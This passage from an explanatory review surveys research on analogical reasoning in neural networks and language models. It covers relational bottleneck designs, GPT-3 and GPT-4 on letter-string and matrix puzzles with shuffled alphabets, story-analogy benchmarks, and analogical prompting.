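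For instance, the sequences "dog, cat, dog" and "plane, car, plane" both have the pattern ABA. An ordinary network processes the animals and the vehicles themselves, and it may learn a rule that works only for animals. A network with a relational bottleneck first turns each picture into a vector and then compares the vectors in pairs by their *inner product*, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Suppose dog = (1, 0), cat = (0, 1), plane = (0.6, 0.8) and car = (0.8, −0.6). The inner product of each vector with itself is 1, while dog with cat and plane with car both give 0. Both sequences therefore produce the same table:

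| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rest of the network receives only this table, so whatever it learns about the animals also applies to the vehicles. Relations that work in one direction, such as "larger than", need two different vectors for each object, one for each role. Using two vectors lets the method represent any relation between two objects, but it also weakens the guarantee that only relations reach the rest of the network. If the second vector were the same for every object, the inner product would depend only on the first object and could pass on one of that object's attributes.

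Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020) tested an early design of this kind, the Emergent Symbol Binding Network, in *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*. Its memory has two columns, one for the vector of each picture and one for a label that the controller, a separate part of the network, generates. When a new picture arrives, the network compares it with the stored pictures and gives the controller the label of the best match. In "dog, cat, dog", the third picture retrieves the label of the first. The controller can therefore detect that the first item has returned without receiving the picture of the dog.

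The experiment used pictures of 100 written characters. In one task, the network had to work out whether the first row followed the pattern ABA, ABB or AAA, and then choose from four options to complete a second row with the same pattern. In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues found that seven-month-old babies can detect such patterns in syllables like "ga ni ga" and recognise them in new syllables. In another task, the network was given a pair of characters, either identical or different, and had to find which of two other pairs had the same relation. The other tasks were to judge whether two characters were the same and to find the missing member of a set of three.

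In the hardest version, the networks trained on five of the characters and had to solve puzzles made from the other 95. For the same-or-different task, they trained on two characters and were tested on the other 98. The ESBN got at least 95 per cent right on all four tasks. Six other designs failed to generalise in these conditions, including a transformer (the design behind most language models) and a relation network (the basis for WReN). Most of them could do the tasks when all the characters had appeared in training, so they usually struggled with the new characters rather than the rule itself.

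This is good evidence that a network can apply a rule to objects it has never seen, but it has two limitations. First, all the networks used a technique that rescales each picture's vector relative to the others in the same puzzle, and they generalised much worse without it, so the memory was only part of the reason for the success. Second, the puzzles were very simple. Each had one rule and required only judging whether characters were the same. PGM puzzles contain far more objects. *Slot Abstractors* (2024), which tests a later design on PGM, reports up to 144 objects per puzzle, compared with a maximum of six in the three other sets of puzzles it uses.

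The dispute over SME also applies to the bottleneck, in a new form. The ESBN learned its own labels, so nobody had to write descriptions for it as people did for SME. But its designers decided that objects shouldn't matter, which is right for ABA patterns and wrong for many other problems. A network that discards everything about individual objects would miss, for example, that a bathtub responds much faster than the atmosphere.

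The main practical advantage of such networks is that they need little data. In their review, Webb and colleagues report that the ESBN can learn some patterns from as few as four examples, while children typically need fewer than 20 and standard networks need thousands. Language models have no such bottleneck built in, although researchers have since found symbol-like mechanisms in some of them. They learn from far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime.

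## Do language models solve analogies in unfamiliar alphabets and matrices?

Researchers trained WReN on 1.2 million matrix puzzles before testing it on new ones. Webb and colleagues instead tested whether GPT-3 could solve analogies *zero-shot*, meaning without worked examples of the task or any direct training on it. They used text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. It outscored students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) on two sets of puzzles written for the study. When other researchers altered the puzzles, both GPT-3 and GPT-4 did much worse. Researchers have since disagreed about what the altered puzzles measure.

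### GPT-3 against students

The digit matrices are three-by-three grids with the last cell missing. This one combines two rules:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 7 1 | 8 9 | 6 3 |
| Row 2 | 6 9 | 7 3 | 5 1 |
| Row 3 | 5 3 | 6 1 | ? |

The left-hand digits go down by one with each row, so the missing cell starts with 4. The right-hand digits in each row are 1, 3 and 9 in some order, so the missing cell ends with 9. Other matrices had one rule or three, and some used logic such as XOR, which turns "4 1" and "1 3" into "4 3".

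UCLA's *GPT-3 can reason about as well as a college student* reports that GPT-3 got 80 per cent of the matrices right, while 40 students, who attempted 32 each, averaged just under 60 per cent. GPT-3 was ahead on every major type of matrix. Its odds of a correct answer were 1.9 times the students' when it had to write the answer, and 6.3 times when it chose from eight options. Some students still beat it, including one who got every matrix right.

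GPT-3 and the students also tended to do worse on the same kinds of matrix, with a correlation of 0.39 between their accuracies across the 32 kinds. Both did worse when digits had to rise or fall steadily, when a matrix combined more kinds of rule, and when matching digits in a logic problem were in different positions. Webb and colleagues saw these patterns as signs of a human-like mapping process. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suggest another explanation that also fits the scores. If people find complex problems hard, the training data probably contains few solutions to them, and a model that relies on its training data will do badly on them too.

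The model receives the digits already separated, whereas someone taking Raven's test must first pick out the shapes and their features. The students made about as many errors on the digit matrices as people in an earlier study made on Raven's original pictures, so picking out the shapes and features is probably a small part of the difficulty for people.

The second set consisted of letter-string puzzles, the kind that Copycat solved. Webb and colleagues used six types of change:

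| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | `a b c d` becomes `a b c d e` |
| Successor | `a b c d` becomes `a b c e` |
| Predecessor | `b c d e` becomes `a c d e` |
| Remove a redundant letter | `a b b c d e` becomes `a b c d e` |
| Fix the sequence | `a b c w e` becomes `a b c d e` |
| Sort | `a d c b e` becomes `a b c d e` |

In a *zero-generalisation* problem, the solver makes the same change to a similar string, such as `i j k l`. Harder problems also alter the form of the target string. For instance, if the letters come in pairs, the successor rule turns `i i j j k k l l` into `i i j j k k m m`. The hardest problems combine three such alterations.

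GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.8 times those of the 57 students who took this test, mainly because it did better on the zero-generalisation problems. Both GPT-3 and the students did worse with each added alteration. GPT-3's accuracy also fell when Webb and colleagues left out the opening line, "Let's try to complete the pattern", or wrote the problem as a full sentence, but it stayed within one standard deviation of the students' average.

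OpenAI later withdrew this version of GPT-3, so nobody outside the company can repeat the original test exactly. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *A Replication with Open-weights Alternatives*, gave the same matrices and letter strings to Mixtral-8x7B, a model whose parameters are public. Mixtral also did significantly better than people on the matrices but did not surpass them on the letter strings.

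The letter-string result also depends on which people take the test. Lewis and Mitchell reproduced GPT-3's scores on the original problems before GPT-3 was withdrawn. But the people they recruited online did better than the UCLA students on the zero-generalisation problems, which were the main source of GPT-3's lead. They suggest that differences in the participants, or in how the two studies ran the test, may explain the gap. The matrix result is therefore more robust than the letter-string result.

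### Alphabets in a new order

Hodel and West objected to the term "zero-shot". During peer review, Webb and colleagues had acknowledged that GPT-3 might have trained on other letter-string problems, because several web pages discuss them. When Hodel and West asked ChatGPT for an example of such a problem, it gave one. This is weak evidence about GPT-3, since ChatGPT had trained on more data. But Hodel and West argued that anyone who claims zero-shot reasoning has to show that the problems and their variations were absent from the training data, even if that is nearly impossible.

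Hodel and West wrote problems that were less likely to be in the models' training data. They used a shuffled alphabet, which they included with every question. Its first half is `x y l k w b f z t n j r q`, and its second half, which follows straight on, is `a h v g m u o p d i c s e`.

Suppose that `q a h v` becomes `q a h m`, and `k w b f` has to change in the same way. The first three letters stay the same. In this alphabet, v is followed by g and then m, so the last letter has moved two places. The letter two places after f is t, so the answer is `k w b t`. Someone who applied this rule but mistakenly used the ordinary alphabet would answer `k w b h`. Someone who applied the literal rule that the last letter becomes m would answer `k w b m`.

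On problems like this one, GPT-3 got less than 10 per cent right for four of the six types of change. It did about as well as before only at removing a redundant letter and at sorting. Both use only letters already in the string, so the solver never has to produce a new one from the alphabet. A group of 121 students at the University of Washington did about as well on the altered problems as on the originals.

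Hodel and West had changed both the order of the alphabet and the size of the step. They also tested the larger step alone, using the ordinary alphabet, with problems such as `a b c d` becomes `a b c f`. GPT-3's accuracy fell for every problem type except removing a redundant letter. The unfamiliar alphabet therefore doesn't explain all of GPT-3's difficulty, although a two-letter step may also be rare in training data.

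Lewis and Mitchell changed the alphabet more gradually. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, made seven alphabets of each kind, and used only one-letter steps in the zero-generalisation problems. They also wrote problems with ordered lists of symbols. The table gives the accuracy of people and three OpenAI models, pooled across all the alphabets.

| Alterations to the target | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
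|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-generalisation) | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| One | 35.8% | 33.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| Two | 31.7% | 19.4% | 13.1% | 21.9% |
| Three | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |

The averages include the ordinary alphabet, so GPT-4's 45.2 per cent is not its score on unfamiliar alphabets. Symbols made up 14 per cent of the zero-generalisation problems that people solved, but only 2 per cent of those given to the models. The models did worst on symbols, so the same mix of problems would have widened the gap between them and people. On these problems, people's accuracy stayed roughly level from one alphabet to the next, while all three models became less accurate, most sharply on symbols.

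Lewis and Mitchell's evidence that people cope with unfamiliar alphabets and the models don't comes mostly from the simplest puzzles. The contrast is much weaker on harder problems. With three alterations, people got only about a quarter right, and unfamiliar alphabets made little difference to people or models because both were already doing badly. People's accuracy also fell substantially on symbol problems with a single alteration.

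Lewis and Mitchell then sorted a sample of wrong answers to the simple problems. About 39 per cent of people's errors followed a different rule that also fitted the example, compared with 22 per cent of GPT-4's and 6 per cent of GPT-3's. Both models more often applied a rule that didn't fit the example, such as adding a letter to the end when they should have replaced the last one. Both also sometimes used the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the question, which very few people did. This error is the most direct sign in these experiments that the models relied on familiar material.

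### Is counting the obstacle?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the shuffled alphabets test precise counting as well as analogy. They argue that solving these problems requires converting letters into their positions in the new alphabet, and language models are known to count badly. Psychologists call such an extra requirement an *auxiliary task demand*. For example, a child who can reason may still fail a reasoning test because the instructions are too long.

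Webb and colleagues tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs. GPT-4 alone got 21.7 per cent of the shuffled-alphabet problems right. With code, it did about as well as the 196 people who took the same test. When this version was told not to run code, its accuracy dropped to 22.5 per cent, so the improvement came from running programs. GPT-4 did somewhat better when it wrote out its reasoning without code, but still much worse than people. These scores are only for GPT-4 and are weak evidence about reasoning models.

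An earlier version of the reply (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) includes GPT-4's full solution to the `k w b f` problem. GPT-4 first wrote a program that looked up the positions of the letters, counting from zero. The program turned `q a h v` into 12, 13, 14, 15 and `q a h m` into 12, 13, 14, 17. GPT-4 then wrote that only the last item had changed, moving up by two. A second program added two to the position of `f`, looked up the letter there and printed `k w b t`.

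Nobody had told GPT-4 to use code or mentioned that positions might matter. The problems were online before its training data ended in December 2023, so it might have seen them. To check, Webb and colleagues wrote new problems with another shuffled alphabet, and GPT-4 with code did almost as well on those. They also tried an older GPT-4 whose training data ended before the problems appeared. Without code, the two versions did about equally badly. Memory of the problems therefore can't explain the improvement.

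The earlier version also breaks down the results with code by type of change, with 20 problems of each type:

| Type | Correct answers | Errors | Errors that fit another valid rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| Remove a redundant letter | 18 | 2 | 1 |
| Predecessor | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Extend the sequence | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Sort | 6 | 14 | 6 |
| Fix the sequence | 0 | 20 | 16 |

GPT-4 with code got 70 of the 120 problems right, or 58 per cent, so "human level" on this test is far from perfect. It did very well when the answer depended on moving a fixed number of places in the alphabet, and poorly on sorting and fixing sequences. But many of its errors were reasonable. In one sorting problem, `x k l y w` becomes `x y l k w`, and the solver has to change `h r q a j` in the same way. The answer counted as correct was `j r q a h`, which puts the letters in the order of the problem's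 alphabet. Swapping the second and fourth letters also explains the example, but gives `h a q r j`.

All nine of GPT-4's errors in extending a sequence came from problems with two-letter steps, where it wrongly assumed the step was one letter and didn't run code to measure it. It got only one such problem right, and that time it had measured the step with code. This pattern supports Webb and colleagues' explanation.

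### Is finding the relation a side task?

Lewis and Mitchell reject the premise that letters have to be turned into numbers. If `b f z t` becomes `b f z n` in the same shuffled alphabet, a solver only has to see that n comes straight after t, not that t is the ninth letter. The letter straight after c is s, so `p d i c` becomes `p d i s`, and the solver doesn't need to know that c is the twenty-fourth letter. Hofstadter and Mitchell designed letter strings to study general mechanisms of analogy and deliberately excluded arithmetic about the alphabet. On this view, a solver that succeeds by subtracting positions isn't using the kind of reasoning the puzzles were designed to study.

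GPT-4 also seemed able to follow the order of the shuffled alphabets, as it did with the symbol lists. When Lewis and Mitchell asked it for the next letter, it was always right, and when they asked for the previous letter, it was right 97 per cent of the time when letters had moved. Webb and colleagues instead asked how many places apart two letters were in a shuffled alphabet. The correct answers were all between two places back and two places forward, but GPT-4 was right only 10.8 per cent of the time, which is worse than picking one of those answers at random.

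The two results are compatible because they concern different steps of an analogy. Lewis and Mitchell gave GPT-4 a letter and a relation and asked for the second letter, which is the last step of the puzzle. A solver first has to find the relation between two given letters. Their check doesn't cover that first step, so Webb and colleagues have identified a real weakness that it missed. GPT-4 might still have recognised that n follows t without being able to say how far apart they are.

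But finding the relation is hard to dismiss as an auxiliary demand. It is a large part of the analogy in a simple letter-string puzzle, where the letters are given and the strings are easy to align. Webb and colleagues write that GPT-4 used code only to convert letters into positions, but in their own example code also applied the rule and assembled the answer. Between the conversion and those later steps, GPT-4 itself identified that 15 had become 17 and decided that 6 should become 8.

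Webb and colleagues anticipate the objection that this turns an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one about numbers. They reply that people also solve problems by mapping a new situation onto one they know. This is a fair point, and GPT-4 chose the conversion itself, whereas people wrote SME's descriptions for it. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4 could find and transfer a rule once it had the positions, which the theory of pure imitation doesn't predict. It is much weaker evidence that GPT-4 could reason directly with an order it had just been given. *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (2024) leaves open whether the failures on altered problems come from a lack of analogical reasoning or only from auxiliary demands.

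Stevenson and colleagues tested four other models, each from a different company, alongside 62 adults and 42 children aged seven to nine on short letter-string problems. Each problem came in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of keyboard symbols. The models received the Greek letters as words, such as "alpha", and a worked example that people didn't get.

| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
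|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o was well ahead of the children in the Latin alphabet but well behind them on symbols, while the children's accuracy hardly changed. Hodel and West had pointed out that scoring below adults can't show that someone lacks an ability, because children score below adults on many tests and can still reason by analogy. GPT-4o's drop between alphabets is better evidence of a missing ability than its score on symbols.

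Stevenson and colleagues also asked the models which letter came one or two places before or after another. All four did worse at two places than at one, which fits the counting explanation. Llama 3.1 also did badly on the symbol list in this task, so it may have failed the symbol analogies because it couldn't follow the list. Claude 3.5's results are harder to explain this way, because it answered these questions about equally well for all three lists, yet its accuracy on the analogies fell from 68 to 46 per cent.

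The models also had trouble with rules that involve hardly any counting. In one problem, `c d` becomes `b d`, so `m m n n` should become `l l n n`. This requires only the letter before m, and the models were good at naming preceding letters when asked directly. Yet all four models did worst on this problem, and GPT-4o answered `l m m n` in six of its runs. It was also the hardest problem for the children, who got it right 38 per cent of the time, about as often as GPT-4o.

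Stevenson and colleagues then gave the models simpler problems that each tested one rule. All four models could repeat letters or symbols in every alphabet, but on the symbol list they had trouble finding the previous symbol and the symbol two places ahead. Repeating a symbol requires no knowledge of the list, and neither does removing a redundant letter, which GPT-3 could still do in the shuffled alphabet. The models' common weakness in these results is using the order of an unfamiliar list. This involves counting, but models can fail even when they only have to go back one place.

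### Moving the blank

Lewis and Mitchell altered the digit matrices in two ways, by replacing the digits with symbols and by moving the blank to a random position. For example, in a matrix with the rows "3 5 7", "1 3 5" and "5 7 9", the digits rise by two across each row. Hiding the first 3 instead of the last 9 leaves the rule unchanged, but the solver has to work backwards from 5. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-3 by then, so Lewis and Mitchell tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

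| | Original digits | Blank moved | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

When symbols replaced the digits in the matrices, the models' performance held up and they still did better than people. Only the logic problems became slightly harder for them. This is good evidence that GPT-4 did not solve the matrices by recalling familiar digits. But Mitchell's verdict on the study as a whole is that "if you poke them more, they don't hold up", as reported in the Santa Fe Institute's *Study: Large language models still lack general reasoning skills*.

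The symbol matrices were easier than the symbol alphabets in one respect, because the solver didn't have to work out which symbol comes next. Symbols have no natural order, so Lewis and Mitchell left out the matrices in which digits rise or fall. In the rest, the solver has to notice which symbols are the same and which are missing. GPT-4's success here is therefore consistent with both the results on repetition and its failures in the symbol alphabets.

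Moving the blank lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 33 percentage points, while people's accuracy rose slightly. GPT-4's accuracy fell for every kind of matrix, including those with no rising or falling sequence. Webb and colleagues' reply doesn't cover this result, because it tests only shuffled alphabets. The counting explanation doesn't easily extend to it either, because the grid still has nine cells, the digits keep their usual order, and no new list needs to be indexed. In a check with one simple matrix, GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine positions, while GPT-3.5 did so in six.

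A more likely explanation is that the original layout suits a system trained to predict the next piece of text. When the blank comes last, the answer continues the pattern. When it comes earlier, the model has to use cells on both sides of the blank and give its answer after the later cells. Webb and colleagues could call this another auxiliary demand. But if every failed variant is attributed to a new demand, the claim that the model has the underlying ability becomes very hard to test. To avoid this, researchers would have to name the missing skill in advance, measure it separately, and check that supplying it restores the score, as Webb and colleagues did with code for the shuffled alphabets.

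GPT-4 still solved nearly half of the matrices when the blank was moved. It had to write the answers rather than choose from a list, so guessing would have scored close to zero. It could apply many of the rules in the new layout, but much less reliably than in the original one. Accuracy on the original matrices, where both GPT models scored about ten points higher than people, did not predict this drop.

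## Do language models find shared structure beneath different stories?

Letter-string and matrix problems give the solver nearly all the information needed, whereas a story may leave its causes unstated. Two stories can also contain the same events but connect them differently. To test whether a model relies on surface similarity or on relations, researchers can include a wrong answer that looks more like the source story than the right answer does. In such tests, GPT-4 chose the wrong answer more than half the time. Models from late 2025 do much better overall, though it is unclear how well they handle the hardest cases.

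### The mule and the pears

Webb and colleagues gave GPT-3 and GPT-4 18 story problems from earlier research on human analogy. In one of them, a mule called Julius finds some pears on a window sill. They look rotten to him and he wants to find out if he is right, but he can't reach them and is disappointed. The solver has to decide which of two other stories is the better analogy, or whether they are equally good:

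- Cindy sees some records that look bad to her. She wants to buy them to test her hunch, but she can't afford them and is disappointed.
- Cindy sees some records that she wants but can't afford. After getting over her disappointment, she decides that they are probably boring.

In both stories, Julius corresponds to Cindy and the pears to the records, so matching characters and objects doesn't help. The solver has to compare causes. Julius wants the pears because he suspects they are bad. Cindy wants the records for the same reason in the first story, so that story is the right answer. In the second, she forms her low opinion of them after she fails, like the fox in Aesop's fable who decides the grapes he can't reach are sour.

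Both models beat chance but did worse than people. Lewis and Mitchell noticed that GPT-4 got 16 of the 18 problems right when the correct story came first, but only 11 when it came second. They repeated the test and found the same bias, with scores of 18 and 13. People scored 78 per cent in both orders.

GPT-4 changed its answer on five problems when only the order changed. But it got the other 13 right in both orders, and its overall score of 86 per cent was higher than people's. The order effect is good evidence that something other than causal structure influenced GPT-4's answers, but it isn't evidence that GPT-4 missed the structure altogether.

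Lewis and Mitchell also noticed a possible shortcut. The correct stories often follow the source sentence by sentence, so that Julius's remark about rotten pears lines up with Cindy's remark about bad records, while the incorrect stories don't. They rewrote each correct story to remove this parallel. The new version about Cindy has three sentences instead of six but keeps the same causes. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86 to 72 per cent and people's from 78 to 70 per cent, so both seem to have benefited from the parallel wording. GPT-4's larger fall amounts to five answers out of 36, too few to establish that GPT-4 depended on the wording more than people did.

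### Near and far analogies

*StoryAnalogy* (Cheng, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) contains 24,388 pairs of stories, most of them only a sentence or two long. Crowdworkers rated how similar each pair's subjects were and, separately, how similar its relations were, both on a scale from 0 to 3. For example, a stream that becomes a river and a child who grows into an adult scored 0.6 for subjects and 2.8 for relations.

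Cheng and colleagues turned some of these pairs into multiple-choice questions. In one question, the source story is that acid in rainwater breaks down rock, and plants grow in the rock. The right answer is that salty seawater erodes metal, and corals thrive on the metal. One of the wrong answers describes plant roots and plant acids breaking up rock, which shares the source's nouns but not its relations. The other two wrong answers are random stories.

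People got 85.7 per cent right and GPT-3.5 got 37.1 per cent, where guessing would give 25. GPT-3.5 chose the story with similar nouns 55.8 per cent of the time and seldom chose a random one, so it was usually following surface similarity. Unclear instructions may have been part of the problem, because GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from about 34 to 44 per cent when the instructions explained what an analogy is, though this was still far below people's accuracy.

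*ARN* (Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues, 2023) separates far analogies from *near analogies*, which share surface features as well as relations. It uses short stories that crowdworkers wrote to illustrate proverbs, and counts two stories as analogous if they illustrate the same proverb. In one pair, a business owner looks back on early hardships without regret, and a village presenter grows stronger with every obstacle. The solver sees a story and has to choose between an analogous story and a *distractor*, which has a different message. A near distractor resembles the first story in at least three of five respects: characters, relationships, actions, goals and location.

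The table gives accuracy for each combination. The last column gives the accuracy of a program that picks the story whose text is more similar overall. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Analogy | Distractor | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Far | 98.6% | 94.0% | 88.1% | 84.3% |
| Near | Near | 97.2% | 92.5% | 81.3% | 71.5% |
| Far | Far | 96.8% | 57.1% | 50.4% | 12.6% |
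| Far | Near | 91.4% | 29.1% | 21.7% | 1.0% |

GPT-4's score of 29.1 per cent is the most informative result. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, so GPT-4 must have chosen the distractor more often than not. Sourati and colleagues also got similar results when they asked for the most similar story instead of the best analogy, which suggests that the models treated the two questions as much the same. The text-similarity program's scores on far analogies are less informative, because they had used that kind of program to pick the least similar stories.

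A solver can do well in the bottom row just by preferring the less similar story, so a high score there isn't always a good sign either. UnifiedQA, a much smaller model, got 74.6 per cent in that row but only about 61 per cent on near analogies, which are easier.

The test also differs from the one with the mule because two stories can illustrate the same proverb without matching event for event. It therefore measures whether a solver recognises a shared message more than whether it can work out a detailed mapping.

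### Describing stories in general terms

If models fail on far analogies because they compare stories in too much detail, rewriting the stories in more general terms should help. *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a system called YARN. A language model splits each story into events and gives each event several labels. For example, it labels "Johnny had too many projects" as "tasks workload" and labels its role in the story as "struggle". A separate component then scores every possible pair of events and combines the pairs into a one-to-one mapping. Johnny's workload can match a "relationship loss" in another story because both are struggles.

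The labels consistently improved the results, and YARN matched or outperformed language models that compared the stories directly. The language model in effect replaces the people who wrote SME's descriptions, although people still chose the kinds of label to use.

The model still had difficulty choosing the right level of generality. A couple's second anniversary, for example, might suggest the label "planning", but if it follows a series of hardships, "success" describes its role better. The model therefore has to understand the whole story before it can label the parts. Khojasteh and colleagues also traced errors to stories that left causes unstated.

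### Longer stories

In *AnaloBench*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether analogies are harder to recognise in longer stories. They wrote 340 one-sentence stories and grouped the analogous ones, such as "You can't pour from an empty cup" and "A fallen tree cannot provide shade". They then used GPT-4 to expand each story into two longer versions, of about 10 and 30 sentences, adding detail around the same relations. The task was to pick, from four options, the story analogous to a given one.

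| Length | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sentence | 96.0% | 89.1% | 65.3% | 68.2% |
| 10 sentences | 72.5% | 66.5% | 46.4% | 30.2% |
| 30 sentences | 73.3% | 60.7% | 30.8% | 25.9% |

GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 fell almost to 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. Larger models did better than smaller ones on single sentences, but size made little difference with longer stories. GPT-4 did about as well on stories that Claude had expanded, so its own writing style doesn't explain its lead.

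People also found the longer stories harder, but they did no worse with 30 sentences than with 10. Some said the extra detail made the options easier to tell apart. Three people answered separately and then settled disagreements by discussion, so the scores probably overstate how well one person would do alone.

The gap between GPT-4 and people on the longest stories is uncertain. The table puts it at 12.6 points, but the introduction to *AnaloBench* gives 28.8. People answered only 30 of the longest questions, and GPT-4 scored 22.7 per cent in a separate check on the ones they got right. If those 30 questions were unusually hard for GPT-4, the gap in the table is too small.

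### Newer models and their internal values

There is much less evidence about recent models. Donvito and Lieto knew of no systematic assessment of systems such as GPT-5.2 on analogies and metaphors. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) partly fills this gap with the proverb stories. It also compares prompting with probing as ways of finding out what a model can do. *Prompting* means asking the model and scoring its answer. *Probing* means recording the model's internal values while it processes a text, then training a small separate program, called a probe, to get the answer from those values. A probe may succeed where prompting fails if the model holds information that it doesn't use in its answers.

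In the story task, the model or probe had to rank a set of stories by how closely they paralleled a given one. The score is *mean average precision*, which is 1 if all the true matches come first. It is calculated by finding, at each true match, the share of stories ranked so far that are true matches, and then averaging those shares. If the only two true matches come first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, so the score is 0.75.

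A second task was to find phrases that echo one another, such as "strength might be weakened" and "health might be wounded", in Latin sermons by Augustine of Hippo.

| | Llama 3, probed | Llama 3, prompted | GPT-5.2, prompted | Claude Opus 4.5, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Phrases in sermons | 0.93 | 0.17–0.18 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

McGovern and colleagues conclude from the sermons that small models, here Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters, encode rhetorical patterns they can't use when prompted. But phrases that echo one another are usually close together, and a program that used only the distance between them scored 0.98, better than the probe. The Llama models had processed each sermon as a whole, so their internal values could contain information about each phrase's position. When McGovern and colleagues prompted the models, they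 shuffled the phrases to remove this clue. The difference between 0.93 and 0.18 may therefore come from the clue and not from hidden knowledge of rhetoric.

The story results show no such gap. When prompted, the Llama models ranked a true match above a false one slightly less than half the time, no better than chance, and probes of their internal values did little better. This doesn't rule out relevant processing in other models, and *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) reports signs that language models align parallel relations internally.

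GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 ranked the true match higher about 89 per cent of the time. GPT-4 had averaged 68 per cent when choosing between two of these stories, though the tests differ too much for an exact comparison. McGovern and colleagues mixed near and far analogies and didn't report separate results for them. If half the true matches were near analogies and the new models ranked all of those correctly, then to reach 89 per cent overall they would still need about 78 per cent on the far ones, well above GPT-4's scores. The improvement therefore probably extends to far analogies. But the proverb stories had already been public for years, so the newer models may have trained on them.

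### Finding an analogy instead of judging one

All these tests give the solver the stories to compare. In Gick and Holyoak's experiments, most people could use the fortress story once they had a hint, but few thought of it on their own. Ye and colleagues came a little closer to testing whether models can find analogies on their own by asking GPT-4 and Claude 2 to pick the ten best analogies from a list of 200 stories. Both did little better than random selection, except for GPT-4 on single-sentence stories. Ye and colleagues still told the models to look for analogies, and the longest list ran to about 110,000 tokens, so the amount of text may explain the poor results.

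Cheng and colleagues found that one of OpenAI's embedding models was moderately good at predicting how people rated the similarity of two stories. But its predictions had almost no correlation with a score that rises with shared relations and falls with shared subjects. A search program that compares vector embeddings like these would tend to retrieve stories that are similar on the surface, much as human memory does.

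GPT-3.5 was better at writing new analogies than at recognising them. Given 40 source stories, it wrote analogies that human judges accepted 76 per cent of the time, about twice its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The writing task allows any convenient subject and has no plausible wrong answers to reject. The result shows that GPT-3.5 could produce analogies on request, but not that it would produce a useful one while solving a problem.

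In *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners*, Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried to make models find shared structure with a method called *analogical prompting*. They told the model to recall a few relevant problems, solve them, and then solve the new one. One problem was to find the probability that both pilots in a crew of six get fish when three steak and three fish meals are handed out at random. GPT-3.5 first wrote three problems about drawing coloured balls or marbles from a container without putting them back. It then solved the original in the same way, as 3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5.

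On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-3.5 scored 37.3 per cent when told to recall related problems first and 33.9 per cent when told only to think step by step. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, its score rose from 75.8 to 77.8 per cent. Yasunaga and colleagues then checked 100 answers by hand. The recalled problems were relevant for 44 of the 50 correct answers and 40 of the 50 wrong ones, so relevance alone did little to distinguish the two groups. In eight of the wrong answers, the model had followed its own example too closely.

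In *Relevant or Random*, Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether relevance matters by telling GPT-3.5 to write unrelated examples instead, including some about how to bake cookies or how photosynthesis works. The last column covers five tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of mostly logical and verbal problems.

| Examples the model wrote for itself | GSM8K | MATH | BIG-Bench Hard |
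|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant problems | 71.5% | 33.3% | 63.2% |
| Random problems of the same type | 75.1% | 36.3% | 60.4% |
| Random problems of other types | 76.3% | 34.1% | 56.4% |
| Biology questions | 75.3% | 34.6% | 61.7% |

Relevant examples gave the best results on BIG-Bench Hard but the worst on both sets of maths problems. They also gave the worst results for two versions of Llama, which were tested only on GSM8K. A question about photosynthesis shares no useful relations with an algebra problem, so the model can't have been mapping one onto the other.

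Accuracy on MATH was lower with relevant examples (37.0 per cent) than with random maths problems (39.2 per cent), seemingly because relevant problems are harder to solve. In a sample of GPT-3.5's examples for MATH, 62 per cent of the relevant ones had correct solutions, compared with 86 per cent of the random maths problems. When Qin and colleagues replaced the answers with mostly correct ones from GPT-4, accuracy rose to 44.4 per cent with relevant examples but only to 40.0 per cent with random maths problems. On GSM8K, the kind of example made almost no difference after the correction.

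Qin and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of the examples matters, not their relevance. Their MATH results suggest something narrower, that relevant examples do help with hard problems if the examples' solutions are right. They also didn't test GPT-3.5 without examples, so the irrelevant biology questions may not have helped at all. They may only have done less harm than relevant problems with wrong solutions.

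Analogical prompting is also a hint, since it tells the model to look for a similar problem. A closer match to Gick and Holyoak's experiment would place a useful story among unrelated ones and later pose the new problem without mentioning a connection, but none of these studies did this. Testing whether a model draws on analogies from its training is even harder because researchers don't control what it has learned. Ye and colleagues left that question to future work for this reason.

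## What happens inside a model when it completes an analogy?

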